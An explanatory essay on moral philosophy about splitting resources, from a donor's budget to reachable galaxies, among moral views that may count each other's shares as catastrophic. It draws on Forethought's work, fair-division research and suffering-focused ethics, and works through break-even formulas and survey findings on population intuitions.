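# When one moral view counts another's share of resources as a catastrophe

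## Why resources might be divided among moral views

A person or a society can respond to deep moral disagreement by letting each of several moral views direct part of the available resources, instead of deciding which view is correct and using everything as it recommends. A moral view here is any theory or outlook that ranks outcomes or acts as better or worse. A person or group may hold it, or an undecided person may give it some credence (degree of belief). The part of the resources that a view directs is its share, and the division as a whole is a split. The resources can be a charity's budget, a country's land or, in the largest versions of the idea, galaxies.

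The main reason to divide resources among moral views is insurance against error. If a single view controlled everything and was mistaken, all the resources would be wasted or used to do harm. If they were divided, only that view's share would be misused. This reasoning works well if each view assigns value only to what its own share produces, but many moral views also assign value to what other shares produce. Someone who thinks factory farming is an atrocity thinks so wherever the farm is and whoever owns it. The value or disvalue that one view assigns to what happens on another view's share is a moral externality, by analogy with economic externalities such as factory smoke that drifts over the neighbours' gardens.

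Moral externalities can be positive. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026) defines a "moral public good" as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the long-term future.) When one group pays for a moral public good, everyone else who wanted it benefits too. Dividing resources becomes difficult when the externalities are negative, especially when one view counts what happens on the other shares as a catastrophe.

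### One undecided donor

In the simplest setting, a single agent does not know which moral view is right. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) begins with such a case, called Torn Up. Jane intends to give away her fortune. One moral theory she finds plausible implies that she should fund an initiative that provides deworming pills to children far away, and another implies that she should support local soup kitchens. She is sure that giving to the lesser cause would be wrong, but after many sleepless nights she is no closer to knowing which cause that is.

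The three philosophers think Jane should divide the money according to her credences. Under this rule, which they call Proportionality, someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources in the way that theory recommends. If Jane had a million dollars and put 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, deworming would get $600,000 and the soup kitchens $400,000.

The most popular rival rule is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. An agent who follows it scores each option by each theory's standards, weights the scores by her credences in the theories, and takes the option with the highest average. This requires a common scale for comparing the reasons given by different theories, and it is far from clear that such a scale exists. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop Proportionality into a fuller theory in which the moral theories bargain with each other, and they count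 it as an advantage that this theory needs no common scale.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how this philanthropic funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, divides its resources among four "worldviews", which are bundles of moral and empirical assumptions. They concern global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the inclusion of animals. Work against factory farming can look vastly more cost-effective than health programmes if animal suffering matters even a little, but it is worthless if animal suffering does not matter at all. More data would not settle whether animal suffering matters, so the funder allocates mostly by how credible it finds each worldview overall. Even if everything could be compared on one scale, it would still have a reason to divide its money, because the best opportunities within any worldview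 run out, and after that the money does more good elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving also sets out the case against splitting resources. An investor diversifies partly to avoid ruin, but philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy, so a donor can put everything behind the best bet. This is a fair objection to splitting out of caution alone, but it has less force for a donor who thinks there is no neutral way to say which bet is best.

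Kaczmarek and colleagues say that two features make Torn Up a favourable case for Proportionality. First, on both theories, the decision is high-stakes compared with Jane's other choices. Second, the two uses of the money are independent, since soup kitchens and deworming neither thwart nor promote each other.

Two of their other cases drop this independence condition. In Mining Safari, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent is equally divided between a theory on which the two kinds of animal have the same moral status and a theory on which canaries have a lower one. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Dividing the bricks between the shafts washes debris into both and kills every animal, which is the worst outcome on both theories. (Blocking neither would save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries.)

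In Procreation, Jane can fund a fertility initiative that leads to two extra births or a contraception initiative that leads to two fewer pregnancies. She is equally divided between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which bringing people into existence makes it worse. If she funds both initiatives equally, their effects cancel out and she might as well have wasted the money. On both theories, funding bed nets against malaria would have been better than doing nothing.

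The two failures have different causes. In the mine, one half of the plan physically wrecks the other. In Procreation, both charities may do what they promised, far apart from each other, and the money still achieves nothing by either theory's standards, because each theory counts the other charity's success as a loss. A split therefore requires the two halves to be independent in value as well as in cause and effect. Distance can make them causally independent, but it can't make them independent in value for a view whose verdict does not depend on distance.

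### Many parties who disagree

In the other setting, several people or groups hold different moral views, perhaps with complete conviction, and have to live with one allocation of resources. Wealth, votes, law or force determines the size of each share, rather than credence as in Jane's case.

By a moral view's own standards, the total value of a division is what that view's share is worth plus what every other share is worth. This calculation is the same whether the views belong to many people or compete in one person's head. Kaczmarek and colleagues rely on this parallel when they give each of Jane's theories an imaginary representative. They also point to the philosopher Toby Ord's work on moral trade, which concerns exchanges between real people that both sides judge to be an improvement because their moral views differ.

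The parallel has limits. Jane can change her allocation by deciding to and doesn't need to enforce an agreement against herself, whereas separate parties can break promises or make threats. Jane may also give 5% credence to a view that no living person holds, and so give it a share that it would never get from a negotiation among actual people.

### Dividing the galaxies

Much of the recent discussion is about outer space, which has enough resources that very different moral views might each be almost fully satisfied. These resources are still finite. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that, on the standard cosmological model, nothing leaving Earth now can ever affect anything more than 16.5 billion light years away. Fewer than 5% of currently observable galaxies are within reach, and the number falls as space expands. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) puts the number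 of reachable galaxies at 20 billion.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a short example of how resources might be divided among moral views. Most people in the example have fairly common-sense ethical views. Their ideal is something like a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others, with Earth restored as a natural paradise. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who think an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives improves it. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the total utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach.

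Both groups then get a future very close to the best they could have had. The common-sense utopia would fit inside the solar system, so its supporters lose little or nothing when the total utilitarians get billions of other galaxies. For the total utilitarians, value rises in proportion to resources, so giving up one galaxy out of 20 billion loses them a negligible fraction of it. Forethought suggests that trade could lead to this arrangement even if one group began as a much smaller minority than the other.

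The inhabitants of the outer galaxies might be quite unlike the people in the Milky Way. Many could be digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Forethought thinks that if digital beings ever exist in vast numbers, they will probably far outnumber biological ones. It also notes that on the total view, the ideal population for a given stock of resources may be an enormous one whose members each have comparatively low welfare.

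The bargain looks good because the two groups want different things. Forethought is much less hopeful about deals between views that both value resources linearly and don't discount the future, since supporters of each have a use for every galaxy. Superficial similarity does not help either. Two people who care about worship but disagree over which deity to worship may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist. If a deal of this kind fails, each side still keeps its own share and uses it as it likes, which is disappointing for both but hardly disastrous.

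Nardo (2025) develops the same idea in more detail in *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay that sorts human values into "mundane" and "exotic". Mundane values, such as raising children or enjoying the weekend, are satisfied at a human scale and are tied to particular places and the near future. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are better satisfied with more resources and give the same weight to all times. Nardo proposes that mundane values get what is near Earth in space and time, and exotic values get distant galaxies and the far future. Nardo pictures the result as shells around the Earth. The innermost is the present world without factory farming or extreme poverty, where people still drive to school and work ordinary jobs. The outermost may contain nobody who could be benefited or harmed, only matter arranged to best serve some idealised value.

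*Stratified Utopia* includes a small model of why this could suit everyone. Let *x* be the fraction of near resources that goes to exotic values and *y* the fraction of distant resources that does. The two sides score an allocation as follows:

- mundane: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic: *x* + 100*y*

If each side gets half of everything, both score 50.5 out of a possible 101. If mundane values get all the near resources and exotic values get all the distant ones, both score 100. Nardo offers a test for such a future, the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle: nobody who imagines the best future should find a loss in it to mourn. The essay gives this arrangement about a 5% chance of happening and expresses more confidence that it is desirable.

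The model sets every moral externality to zero, so neither formula has a term for what the other side does with its resources. When the distant galaxies go to exotic values, the mundane score drops by one point, only because mundane values had some slight use for those galaxies. A large enough negative term for the other side's use of its resources would pull either side's score below what it would get from an empty universe.

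### When one side's utopia is the other side's harm

A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* liked the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle but objected that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative", meaning that each person considers the other's ideal world worse than nothing. One person might see the natural world as a pit of suffering, while another sees life in an environment wholly managed by AI as a kind of torture. The commenter did not think any compromise between them was possible.

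Nardo replied that mundane and exotic values are compatible given the values people actually have, but that this could have been otherwise. Some people, and Nardo named the writer Brian Tomasik, do see nature as the first person in the example does. But they usually care about scale and the long term, so distant resources should matter to them far more than Earth does. One could construct a view that assigns disvalue to any suffering on Earth and is indifferent to everything else. Nardo conceded, "I don't have a good answer for handling such cases", but thought they were rare and that disputes over sacred sites were more common. For example, some people would see it as a loss if no Third Temple were ever built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, while others would see it as a loss if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were torn down to make room for one.

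The follow-up commenter asked for evidence that such views are rare, and noted that Tomasik and people who think nature has intrinsic value both exist, so "somebody is definitely getting shafted in any given future". Nobody in the discussion gave a count of how many people hold such views, and a count probably would not settle much. If each view's share depends on how many people hold it, the holders of a rare view control very little of what happens. For an undecided agent like Jane, each view's share depends on her own credence in it rather than on its number of adherents.

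Moving the exotic values away from Earth protects the mundane ones, but it seems to leave people with exotic values sharing the outer shells, where some of them would regard what others do as terrible. Tomasik's outlook is an example of a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, in some cases absolute priority. If people with such views care most about distant galaxies, their conflict is with total utilitarians, who want to fill those same galaxies with as many lives as possible.

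Forethought remarks in *No Easy Eutopia* that, from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, wide settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe "under any allocation system", and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. On views that prefer a planet of flourishing lives to barren rock, that preserve could forfeit most of the future's potential value. Giving the objectors a share of space, even a generous one, would let them keep that share empty, but it would not stop the settlement they condemn elsewhere.

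## How much a split protects a view that objects to the other shares

Suppose a moral view directs a fraction *w* of all resources. By that view's standards, each unit of resources on its own share produces *a* units of value, and each unit on the other shares produces *b* units of disvalue. If the total stock of resources counts as 1, the whole division is worth

*wa* − (1 − *w*)*b*

Zero on this scale is the value of leaving everything unused. The formula gives a negative total whenever *w* is smaller than *b*/(*a* + *b*), so that fraction is the share a view needs just to break even:

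- 50% if *b* = *a*
- about 91% if *b* = 10*a*
- about 99% if *b* = 100*a*

A view that counts only bads gains nothing from its own share, so *a* is zero and the view breaks even only if it controls all the resources.

A split is still much better for the view than total defeat. If the other side took everything, the outcome would be worth −*b*. Each unit that moves to the view's own share adds *a* and avoids a loss of *b*, so a share of *w* improves on defeat by *w*(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 10, for example, an even split is worth −4.5 and defeat is worth −10. People who object to what their neighbours do therefore have more reason to want a large share than people who don't care. But the split no longer guarantees a result above zero. By contrast, if Jane, the undecided donor, was wrong about one half of her money, she would only have wasted that half.

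The formula assumes that the view condemns everything done with the other shares, and condemns it all equally. This is often too pessimistic. If the view's own share is half, the condemned uses take up only 1% of resources and the rest is neutral, the total is negative only if *b* is more than 50 times *a*. The total becomes negative much more easily when many groups condemn each other. If ten views have equal shares and each condemns the other nine, the division is worse by every view's standards than leaving all the resources unused as soon as *b* exceeds *a*/9.

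Computer scientists who study fair division use a similar model. In *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (Connor, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), each agent's value for an allocation is a sum over all the items, including those that go to other agents. The formula above resembles a simpler case in *Fair Allocation with Special Externalities* (Mishra, Padala and Gujar, 2021), where an agent cares that somebody else has an item but not who has it.

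Some familiar standards of fairness cannot always be met in these models. Proportionality usually requires that each of *n* agents get at least 1/*n* of the value it would get from owning everything. Two agents with *b* = *a* would each need three-quarters of the resources to reach that level. Mishra and colleagues conclude that proportionality needs a new definition. They also study the maximin share, the value an agent could secure by dividing the items into *n* bundles and receiving the worst one. With externalities, it may be impossible to guarantee everyone any fixed fraction of that value, however small.

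Another standard is envy-freeness, which requires that no agent would rather swap bundles with another. Indivisible items can make some envy unavoidable, so researchers often settle for allocations in which removing one item would end any agent's envy of another. Such an allocation always exists if agents care only about their own items. Connor and colleagues proved that it may not exist if agents also care about each other's items, and that the number of removals that might be needed grows with the square root of the number of agents.

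Even a perfectly envy-free split only weakly protects a view that objects to the other shares. Two groups with equal shares who condemn each other's way of life would gain nothing by swapping, so neither envies the other. But if *b* is greater than *a*, both still consider the result worse than an empty universe.

### Splitting compared with a coin toss

Instead of dividing the resources, two sides could toss a fair coin and let the winner direct everything. Under the formula above, this is exactly as good on average as an even split. More generally, a lottery that gives a view a probability *w* of controlling everything has an expected value of *wa* − (1 − *w*)*b*, the same as a guaranteed share of *w*. Splitting can be better on average only if value or disvalue does not grow in proportion to resources.

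For a view that counts only bads, disvalue depends on *s*, the fraction of resources that others use in the way the view condemns. An even split guarantees that *s* is 0.5, while a coin toss for all the resources makes it either 0 or 1. The table shows the disvalue of each option under four assumptions about how disvalue depends on *s*, so lower numbers are better.

| Disvalue | Even split, for certain | Coin toss, on average | Coin toss, worst case |
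|---|---|---|---|
| *s*² | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *s* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *s*/(*s* + 0.01) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 if there is any instance at all, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If disvalue is *s*², each additional unit of the bad thing is worse than the one before, so stopping halfway prevents three-quarters of the harm. Saturating disvalue, such as *s*/(*s* + 0.01), nears its maximum once a small amount of the bad thing exists. Under this formula, the first 1% of resources does about half of the possible damage. Stopping halfway lowers the disvalue only from 0.99 to 0.98, whereas the coin toss has an even chance of preventing all of it.

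Shrinking the other side's share doesn't protect the objecting view much unless that share becomes tiny. If the other side had only 10% of resources, the saturating disvalue would still be 0.91. If it instead had a 10% chance of getting everything, the expected disvalue would be about 0.10.

Someone who cares only about the worst case would choose the split in the first three rows. In the saturating row, however, they would give up an even chance of complete success to make the worst outcome only 0.01 less bad. The last row represents an absolute prohibition, where a single violation counts as a full loss. In that case the split guarantees the same result as losing the toss, so it provides no protection.

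Someone with an absolute prohibition might still refuse to gamble if the prohibition is a side constraint, meaning a limit on what anyone may do that is not weighed against the benefits of breaking it. They might think it wrong to agree to a coin toss that could authorise the forbidden act, whatever the average outcome.

The comparison also depends on how value and disvalue are measured. Forethought defines quantities of value through gambles, so that one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. If disvalue is defined in the same way, saying that it saturates already implies a preference for the toss over the split. Someone who measured disvalue differently, say by counting victims, could regard the first victim as far worse than the thousandth and still be too cautious to gamble.

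Supporters of the common-sense utopia may also have good reason to refuse the coin toss, because a split gives them nearly everything they want and the toss would put all of it at risk.

### Adding up goods and bads

The table leaves out what a view values. Most views that condemn something also value something, and the case for splitting then depends on how they combine the two. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* works through this in asking how flawed a future could be and still count as "mostly great". A mostly-great future has more than half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, on a scale where extinction is zero.

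The relevant views put an upper bound on value. One reason to set one is that unbounded views can seem fanatical. If value rises in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed wonderful civilisation confined to the solar system. With a low enough bound, that civilisation already has close to the maximum value, and the gamble looks foolish.

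There are two ways to apply a bound. Let *G* be the total amount of good, *B* the total amount of bad, and *f* a function that flattens out as the amount grows:

- separate aggregation: *f*(*G*) − *f*(*B*)
- joint aggregation: *f*(*G* − *B*)

The formula for separate aggregation treats goods and bads symmetrically. Forethought compares a mixed outcome, with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, to a pure one, with 5 units of good and no bad. With the curve *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), separate aggregation gives the mixed outcome 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the pure one 0.83. Joint aggregation reverses the ranking, giving the mixed outcome 0.90 and the pure one 0.83.

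Forethought finds it more natural to aggregate goods and bads separately, but doing so makes a view extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is already mostly great. One star system's worth of goods must then be at least halfway to the upper bound. If goods and bads are symmetrical, one star system's worth of bads is at least halfway to the lower bound. Now imagine a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars within reach and uses one part in 10²² for something bad. The bads amount to one star system's worth, which subtracts at least 0.5. The goods can't contribute more than the upper bound of 1, however many stars they fill, so the future falls short of mostly great.

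A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series the essay belongs to, compares this with the world's wealth of $400 trillion and puts the equivalent spending on bad things at less than a ten-millionth of a cent. That figure looks like a slip, since $400 trillion divided by 10²² is about four millionths of a cent, but both amounts are tiny.

The result needs several assumptions besides separate aggregation. The bound has to apply to the difference humanity makes rather than to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large that humanity could change its total value only slightly, and a bounded function of that total would be almost linear over so small a range. But views that bound humanity's difference have a serious defect, because they can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe a better chance of reaching any given level of value.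 The bound must also be low enough that a utopia around one star gets halfway to it. Raising the bound would make small amounts of bad less important, but Forethought replies that the view would then behave more like an unbounded one, on which a mostly-great future requires putting almost all resources to their best use.

Symmetry between goods and bads is a generous assumption. Many people think the worst feasible world is much worse than the best one is good. If they are right, an even smaller amount of bad would be enough. Forethought also doubts that badness has any meaningful lower bound, because it seems one could always make a terrible world twice as bad by making it bigger.

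A civilisation can fall short of mostly great without being a catastrophe. With symmetrical bounds, the civilisation with one bad star system can still be worth about 0.5, as much as a small utopia with no bads. More bads move the total towards zero. It becomes heavily negative only if the lower bound is further from zero than the upper bound, or if there is no lower bound.

Even 1% of the reachable stars is 10²⁰ stars, so the condemned share in a split would be enormously larger than one star system. The bads would therefore be close to their bound whether the other side had 1% of resources or 50%, and the view's own goods would be close to theirs. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar result in which the bads come from threats that people carry out. If a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats, the future has a value of at most zero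 on a view that bounds both goods and bads in this way.

Including goods changes the comparison with a coin toss. If the bounds are 1 and −1, winning the toss is worth nearly 1 and losing it nearly −1, for an average of zero. An even split is also worth zero, because the goods and bads cancel out. The flattening of the goods favours splitting exactly as much as the flattening of the bads favours the toss. If the lower bound were −10 instead, an even split would be worth about −9 and the toss about −4.5 on average. So the toss is better for such a view only if the worst outcome is further below zero than the best outcome is above it.

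Joint aggregation makes a small amount of bad much less important. If 1% of the stars contain bads and the rest contain equally weighty goods, subtracting the bads leaves goods equivalent to 98% of the stars, and the total is very close to the upper bound. In a split, this makes the outcome change sharply around the break-even share. If *b* is ten times *a*, a view with 92% of the resources gets nearly all the value possible, while one with 90% suffers a nearly complete loss, or a vast one if badness has no lower bound.

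Forethought calls the same feature "scale tipping" and thinks it counts against joint aggregation. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to offset them. On joint aggregation, this future is exactly as good as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. It is hard to believe that one star could make so much difference to a future with a million galaxies of bads.

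In the online discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a commenter, OscarD, suggested a joint view that avoids scale tipping. It multiplies average welfare by a function of the number of individuals that flattens out as the number grows. Adding one more happy star system then hardly changes the overall value, because it barely affects either the average or the number. The philosopher William MacAskill, who writes for Forethought, agreed that this view avoids scale tipping and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version. But MacAskill thought the view would still have to concern only the difference humanity makes, and would probably imply that near-term extinction was very good in expectation. OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses.

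### The Saturation View

MacAskill has since proposed a more elaborate bounded view in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It starts from the idea that a future of varied, excellent lives is better than one containing endless copies of the single best life. On this view, all possible types of experience form a landscape. Each good experience lights up its own type and similar types nearby, but adds little light where the landscape is already bright. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus a separate total for bad ones.

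By default, the Saturation View aggregates goods and bads separately and treats them symmetrically. One bad star system need not be as damaging as in Forethought's calculation, though. MacAskill prefers a version in which value grows almost in proportion to the number of similar experiences until that number is very large, and in which getting near the upper bound takes trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. One star system, whether of suffering or of happiness, would then be nowhere near either bound.

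The draft leaves open how to treat bads. They could add up without limit, as on the total view, but MacAskill objects that this would bring back fanaticism, since a minuscule chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. They could instead saturate, with a lower bound either as far from zero as the upper one or further. MacAskill thinks the further bound is natural if the worst worlds are worse than the best ones are good. With that bound, some large and diverse population of suffering lives would be so bad that no population of good lives could make up for it. MacAskill isn't sure whether this is a problem or an advantage.

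If bads saturate, the main difficulty is what MacAskill calls "cheap suffering". Once a world contains enough suffering of a certain kind, more of the same makes it almost no worse. In some situations, adding any amount of such suffering along with one life barely worth living would then be better than doing nothing. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the Saturation View is how it handles very bad worlds, but that every view with a lower bound has a similar problem if it is combined with maximising expected value.

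When disvalue saturates, more suffering adds little disvalue, so there is little reason to limit the other side's share. In the saturating row of the table, expanding the condemned use from half of all resources to all of them adds only 0.01. Someone who held this view would fight hard over the first 1% of resources and hardly care about the last 50%. Few opponents of suffering would accept those priorities. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Saturation View: Some Responses* made the related point that factory farming would be less bad than people often assume if disvalue saturates.

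MacAskill also has a weak intuition that a hell with many distinct tortures is worse than one of the same size with a single torture repeated. When readers disagreed, MacAskill offered a variant, in the follow-up post to *The Saturation View*, with many types of good experience but only one type of bad. If variety makes suffering worse, splitting resources among ten groups that mistreat minds in ten different ways could do more harm than giving the same resources to one group that mistreats them all in the same way. On the variant with one type of bad experience, only the total amount of suffering would matter.

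## Why suffering-focused views object to vast populations

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that "the badness of extra suffering never declines". If Parfit was right, suffering in the thousandth galaxy matters as much as suffering in the first. People with suffering-focused views then have a reason to care about every part of everyone else's share, even if nearly all the inhabitants are happy.

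Suffering-focused views differ in how strongly they object to vast populations. For example, a galaxy might hold one trillion people, with each life scored from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss) and a neutral life scored 0. If 99% of the people are at +50 and the other 1%, or 10 billion people, are at −100, the happy lives add up to 49.5 trillion units and the suffering to 1 trillion.

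The table compares this galaxy with an empty one, which scores zero. The last column changes the example so that only one person suffers.

| View | 10 billion people at −100 | One person at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | +48.5 trillion | about +50 trillion |
| Suffering weighted 10 times | +39.5 trillion | about +50 trillion |
| Suffering weighted 100 times | −50.5 trillion | about +50 trillion |
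| Strict negative utilitarianism | −1 trillion | −100 |
| Lexical threshold at −90 | worse than empty | worse than empty |
| Happiness as absence of suffering | −1 trillion at best | −100 at best |

### Four ways to give suffering priority

Strict negative utilitarianism is the simplest of these views. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, define it as a view that ranks populations only by their total suffering, with less always being better. On this view, the galaxy's value would not change if the happy 99% vanished or became twice as happy.

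Weighted views count both happiness and suffering but give suffering more weight. If a view multiplies suffering by *k*, the galaxy is worth (49.5 − *k*) trillion, so someone who holds the view with *k* below 49.5 would be glad that the galaxy exists. For higher weights, the earlier break-even formula gives the share of all resources that supporters of the view need to offset galaxies like the one in the example. If they would fill their own galaxies with lives at +50 and no suffering, they need just over half at a weight of 100 and 95% at a weight of 1,000.

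The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses a thought experiment to support giving priority to suffering. A traveller has time to visit only one of two planets. The first is empty, and the traveller could create a million happy beings there. The second has 1,000 beings living in misery, and the traveller could give them the means to live happily. Many people would go to the second planet. But their choice doesn't show how much weight they give to suffering, because they may also prefer helping beings who already exist to creating new ones.

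A lexical view gives one consideration complete precedence over another, as the first letter of a word takes precedence over the second in a dictionary. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen explores such a view, without endorsing it, in *The weight of suffering*. According to Southan's *Summary* of the paper, the view holds that no amount of wellbeing can counterbalance a certain level of lifetime suffering. Less severe suffering trades off against happiness as usual. With a threshold at −90, the example galaxy would be very good if its 10 billion sufferers were at −80. If even one of them were at −100, the galaxy would be worse than an empty one, and adding any number of perfectly blissful galaxies would not change that. More people at −100 would still make things worse, so a split that halves their number is worthwhile.

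To support the idea of a threshold, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks whether you would rather die painlessly now or undergo a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. Some people would choose the torture and the bliss, but the Center doubts they could make the same choice for others. Someone on a beach may reasonably walk over hot sand to reach the sea. But if a supercomputer spent 10% of its power on painful moments of walking on sand and 90% on happy moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them, it would be much less clear that this was worth doing, since no one in the sand moments gets to swim. The galaxy resembles the supercomputer because the people who suffer are not the people who benefit.

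Critics often complain that lexical views need an abrupt break, such as an exact temperature at which a hot object starts to cause pain that nothing can outweigh. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, replies that a lexical view need not have one. Vinding also recommends defining the threshold by how bad an experience is rather than by the strength of its cause. The sharp line at −90 in the example is only a convenience.

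In the fourth family of views, happiness is not the opposite of suffering. According to tranquilism, which has roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, a state without craving or discomfort is already perfect, and pleasure matters only because it removes them. The happy people in the galaxy then contribute zero value at best. If each had one unit of background discontent, they would add 0.99 trillion units of disvalue and nearly double the total.

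The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with 1,000 contented monks meditating in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. Nobody can save them, but pressing a button would fill their last minutes with euphoria. Pressing it seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas turning mild suffering into agony for 1,000 people would obviously be terrible. The example is persuasive about people who already lack nothing, but less so as an account of everything people care about. The Center accepts that long-term goals may matter morally as well as moment-to-moment experience.

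### How suffering could arise without malice

These objections apply even if the people running the other shares aren't cruel. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes several ways ordinary aims could cause suffering on a huge scale.

One concern is the spread of wildlife, either by making planets habitable or by sending out microbes. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* points out that the vast majority of sentient wild animals alive at any given time will never reach adulthood. Many starve, die of thirst or succumb to parasites and injuries. Even if settlers brought only bacteria to a planet, pain might well evolve again, because it is so effective at steering animals away from danger. Some researchers argue that many wild animals have good lives on balance, but the paper finds their evidence too weak to justify spreading life, which would be so hard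 to reverse.

Opponents sometimes reply that anyone who objects to new wildlife must also want to exterminate the wildlife on Earth. The paper rejects this by analogy, arguing that someone who condemns conceiving a child with the intention of abandoning it need not approve of killing orphans.

Simulations could also cause suffering. Scientists might rerun evolution on many imaginary planets, and strategists might simulate wars in fine detail. If the simulated creatures were conscious, they would feel their injuries. Tomasik also worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger computing system that resemble the pain processes in animal brains closely enough to suffer. A civilisation might run them everywhere because they are useful.

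In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that sentient "tools", such as farmed animals, robots and simulated minds, could far outnumber the agents who control them. Factory farming shows that indifference can cause suffering, since people developed it to satisfy a taste for meat rather than to hurt animals. If the owners of digital minds were equally indifferent, those minds' welfare would be a side effect of their design, and nobody knows whether it would be positive or negative by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even a little concern from the owners could make a large difference.

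### Would settling space increase suffering?

Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that humans or their descendants will cause more suffering than they reduce if they colonise space, leaving aside any compromises between people with different values. The estimate does not count happiness, so a total utilitarian could accept it and still be enthusiastic about colonisation.

It is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model. Tomasik considers ways that settlement might reduce suffering and finds that most have a counterpart that would increase it at least as much. For example, humanity could rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found any such animals, and environmentalists might want their habitats left alone. Settlers could, however, spread the animals already living on Earth. Life on a planet also uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation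 that captured more could run vastly more minds, so total suffering would probably rise unless very few of them suffered.

The comparison changes if someone else would settle the same region. Let *p* be the probability that others would come if humanity stayed at home, and let *x* be the ratio of the suffering they would cause to the suffering humans would cause. Human settlement reduces expected suffering only if *px* is greater than 1. In Tomasik's example, aliens would cause twice as much suffering as humane settlers, so *p* must be above 50%. But humane people may not stay in control. If there is an even chance that Earth's own settlement turns out as badly as the aliens' would, *p* must be above 75%. Tomasik thinks such a high probability is hard to defend, but cites these uncertain calculations as a main reason he isn't more confident about the overall effect.

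Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing human extinction has positive expected value on most views that judge acts by their consequences. Their main argument is that future people with powerful technology will mostly promote things we would value on reflection, or things we are neutral about, and very few will want exactly what we abhor. Deliberate effort should therefore create much more happiness than misery.

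Simply projecting today's world into space gives them no clear answer. Their model gives a positive result if it weights each creature's welfare by its neuron count, and a negative one if it uses the square root of that count, which gives small wild animals more weight. They add that other colonisers would probably be worse than humans, that humanity might relieve existing suffering elsewhere, and that work against extinction tends to promote peace and cooperation.

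Suffering-focused critics reply that cultures that last tend to favour life and growth, so their descendants may sincerely try to do good by creating enormous populations in which some minds suffer terribly. They also dispute the numbers behind the hope that humanity will relieve suffering elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on the opposite. If the ratio is 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, humanity's survival adds more disvalue than it removes. Other colonisers might also arrive millions or billions of years later than humanity would, when fewer galaxies are within reach, and so cause less suffering in total.

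The argument about intentions seems strongest as a reason to expect far more happiness than suffering, and is much weaker as a reason to expect little suffering in total. A civilisation that succeeded with 99% of its people would produce the galaxy in the example, which strict negative utilitarians would still regard as a disaster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely concede this. They write that, on a strongly suffering-focused view, adding sentient beings to an otherwise empty universe seems bad in any circumstances. From the most sceptical perspective they can construct, they judge targeted work against extinction to be roughly neutral.

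The critics don't recommend trying to cause extinction. They warn that violent or disruptive attempts would discredit the effort to reduce suffering and might bring about other catastrophes instead.

### What surveys have found

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants to find out how ordinary people judge populations. In one, 474 Americans considered a mixture of extreme happiness, like falling in love, and extreme unhappiness, like being tortured. Some judged a world containing both happy and unhappy people, and others judged lives containing both kinds of experience. On average, both groups wanted about 75% happiness before they thought the mixture was better than nothing.

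A second experiment, with 356 participants, used the scale from −100 to +100. On average, participants required 72% of people to be happy when both happiness and suffering were extreme, and 82% when the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme. They may have required more happy than suffering people partly because they believed agony is more intense than joy, so the researchers asked another 278 people about mild happiness and suffering of exactly equal intensity. The average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. By all these averages, a galaxy in which 99% of people are happy is well worth having.

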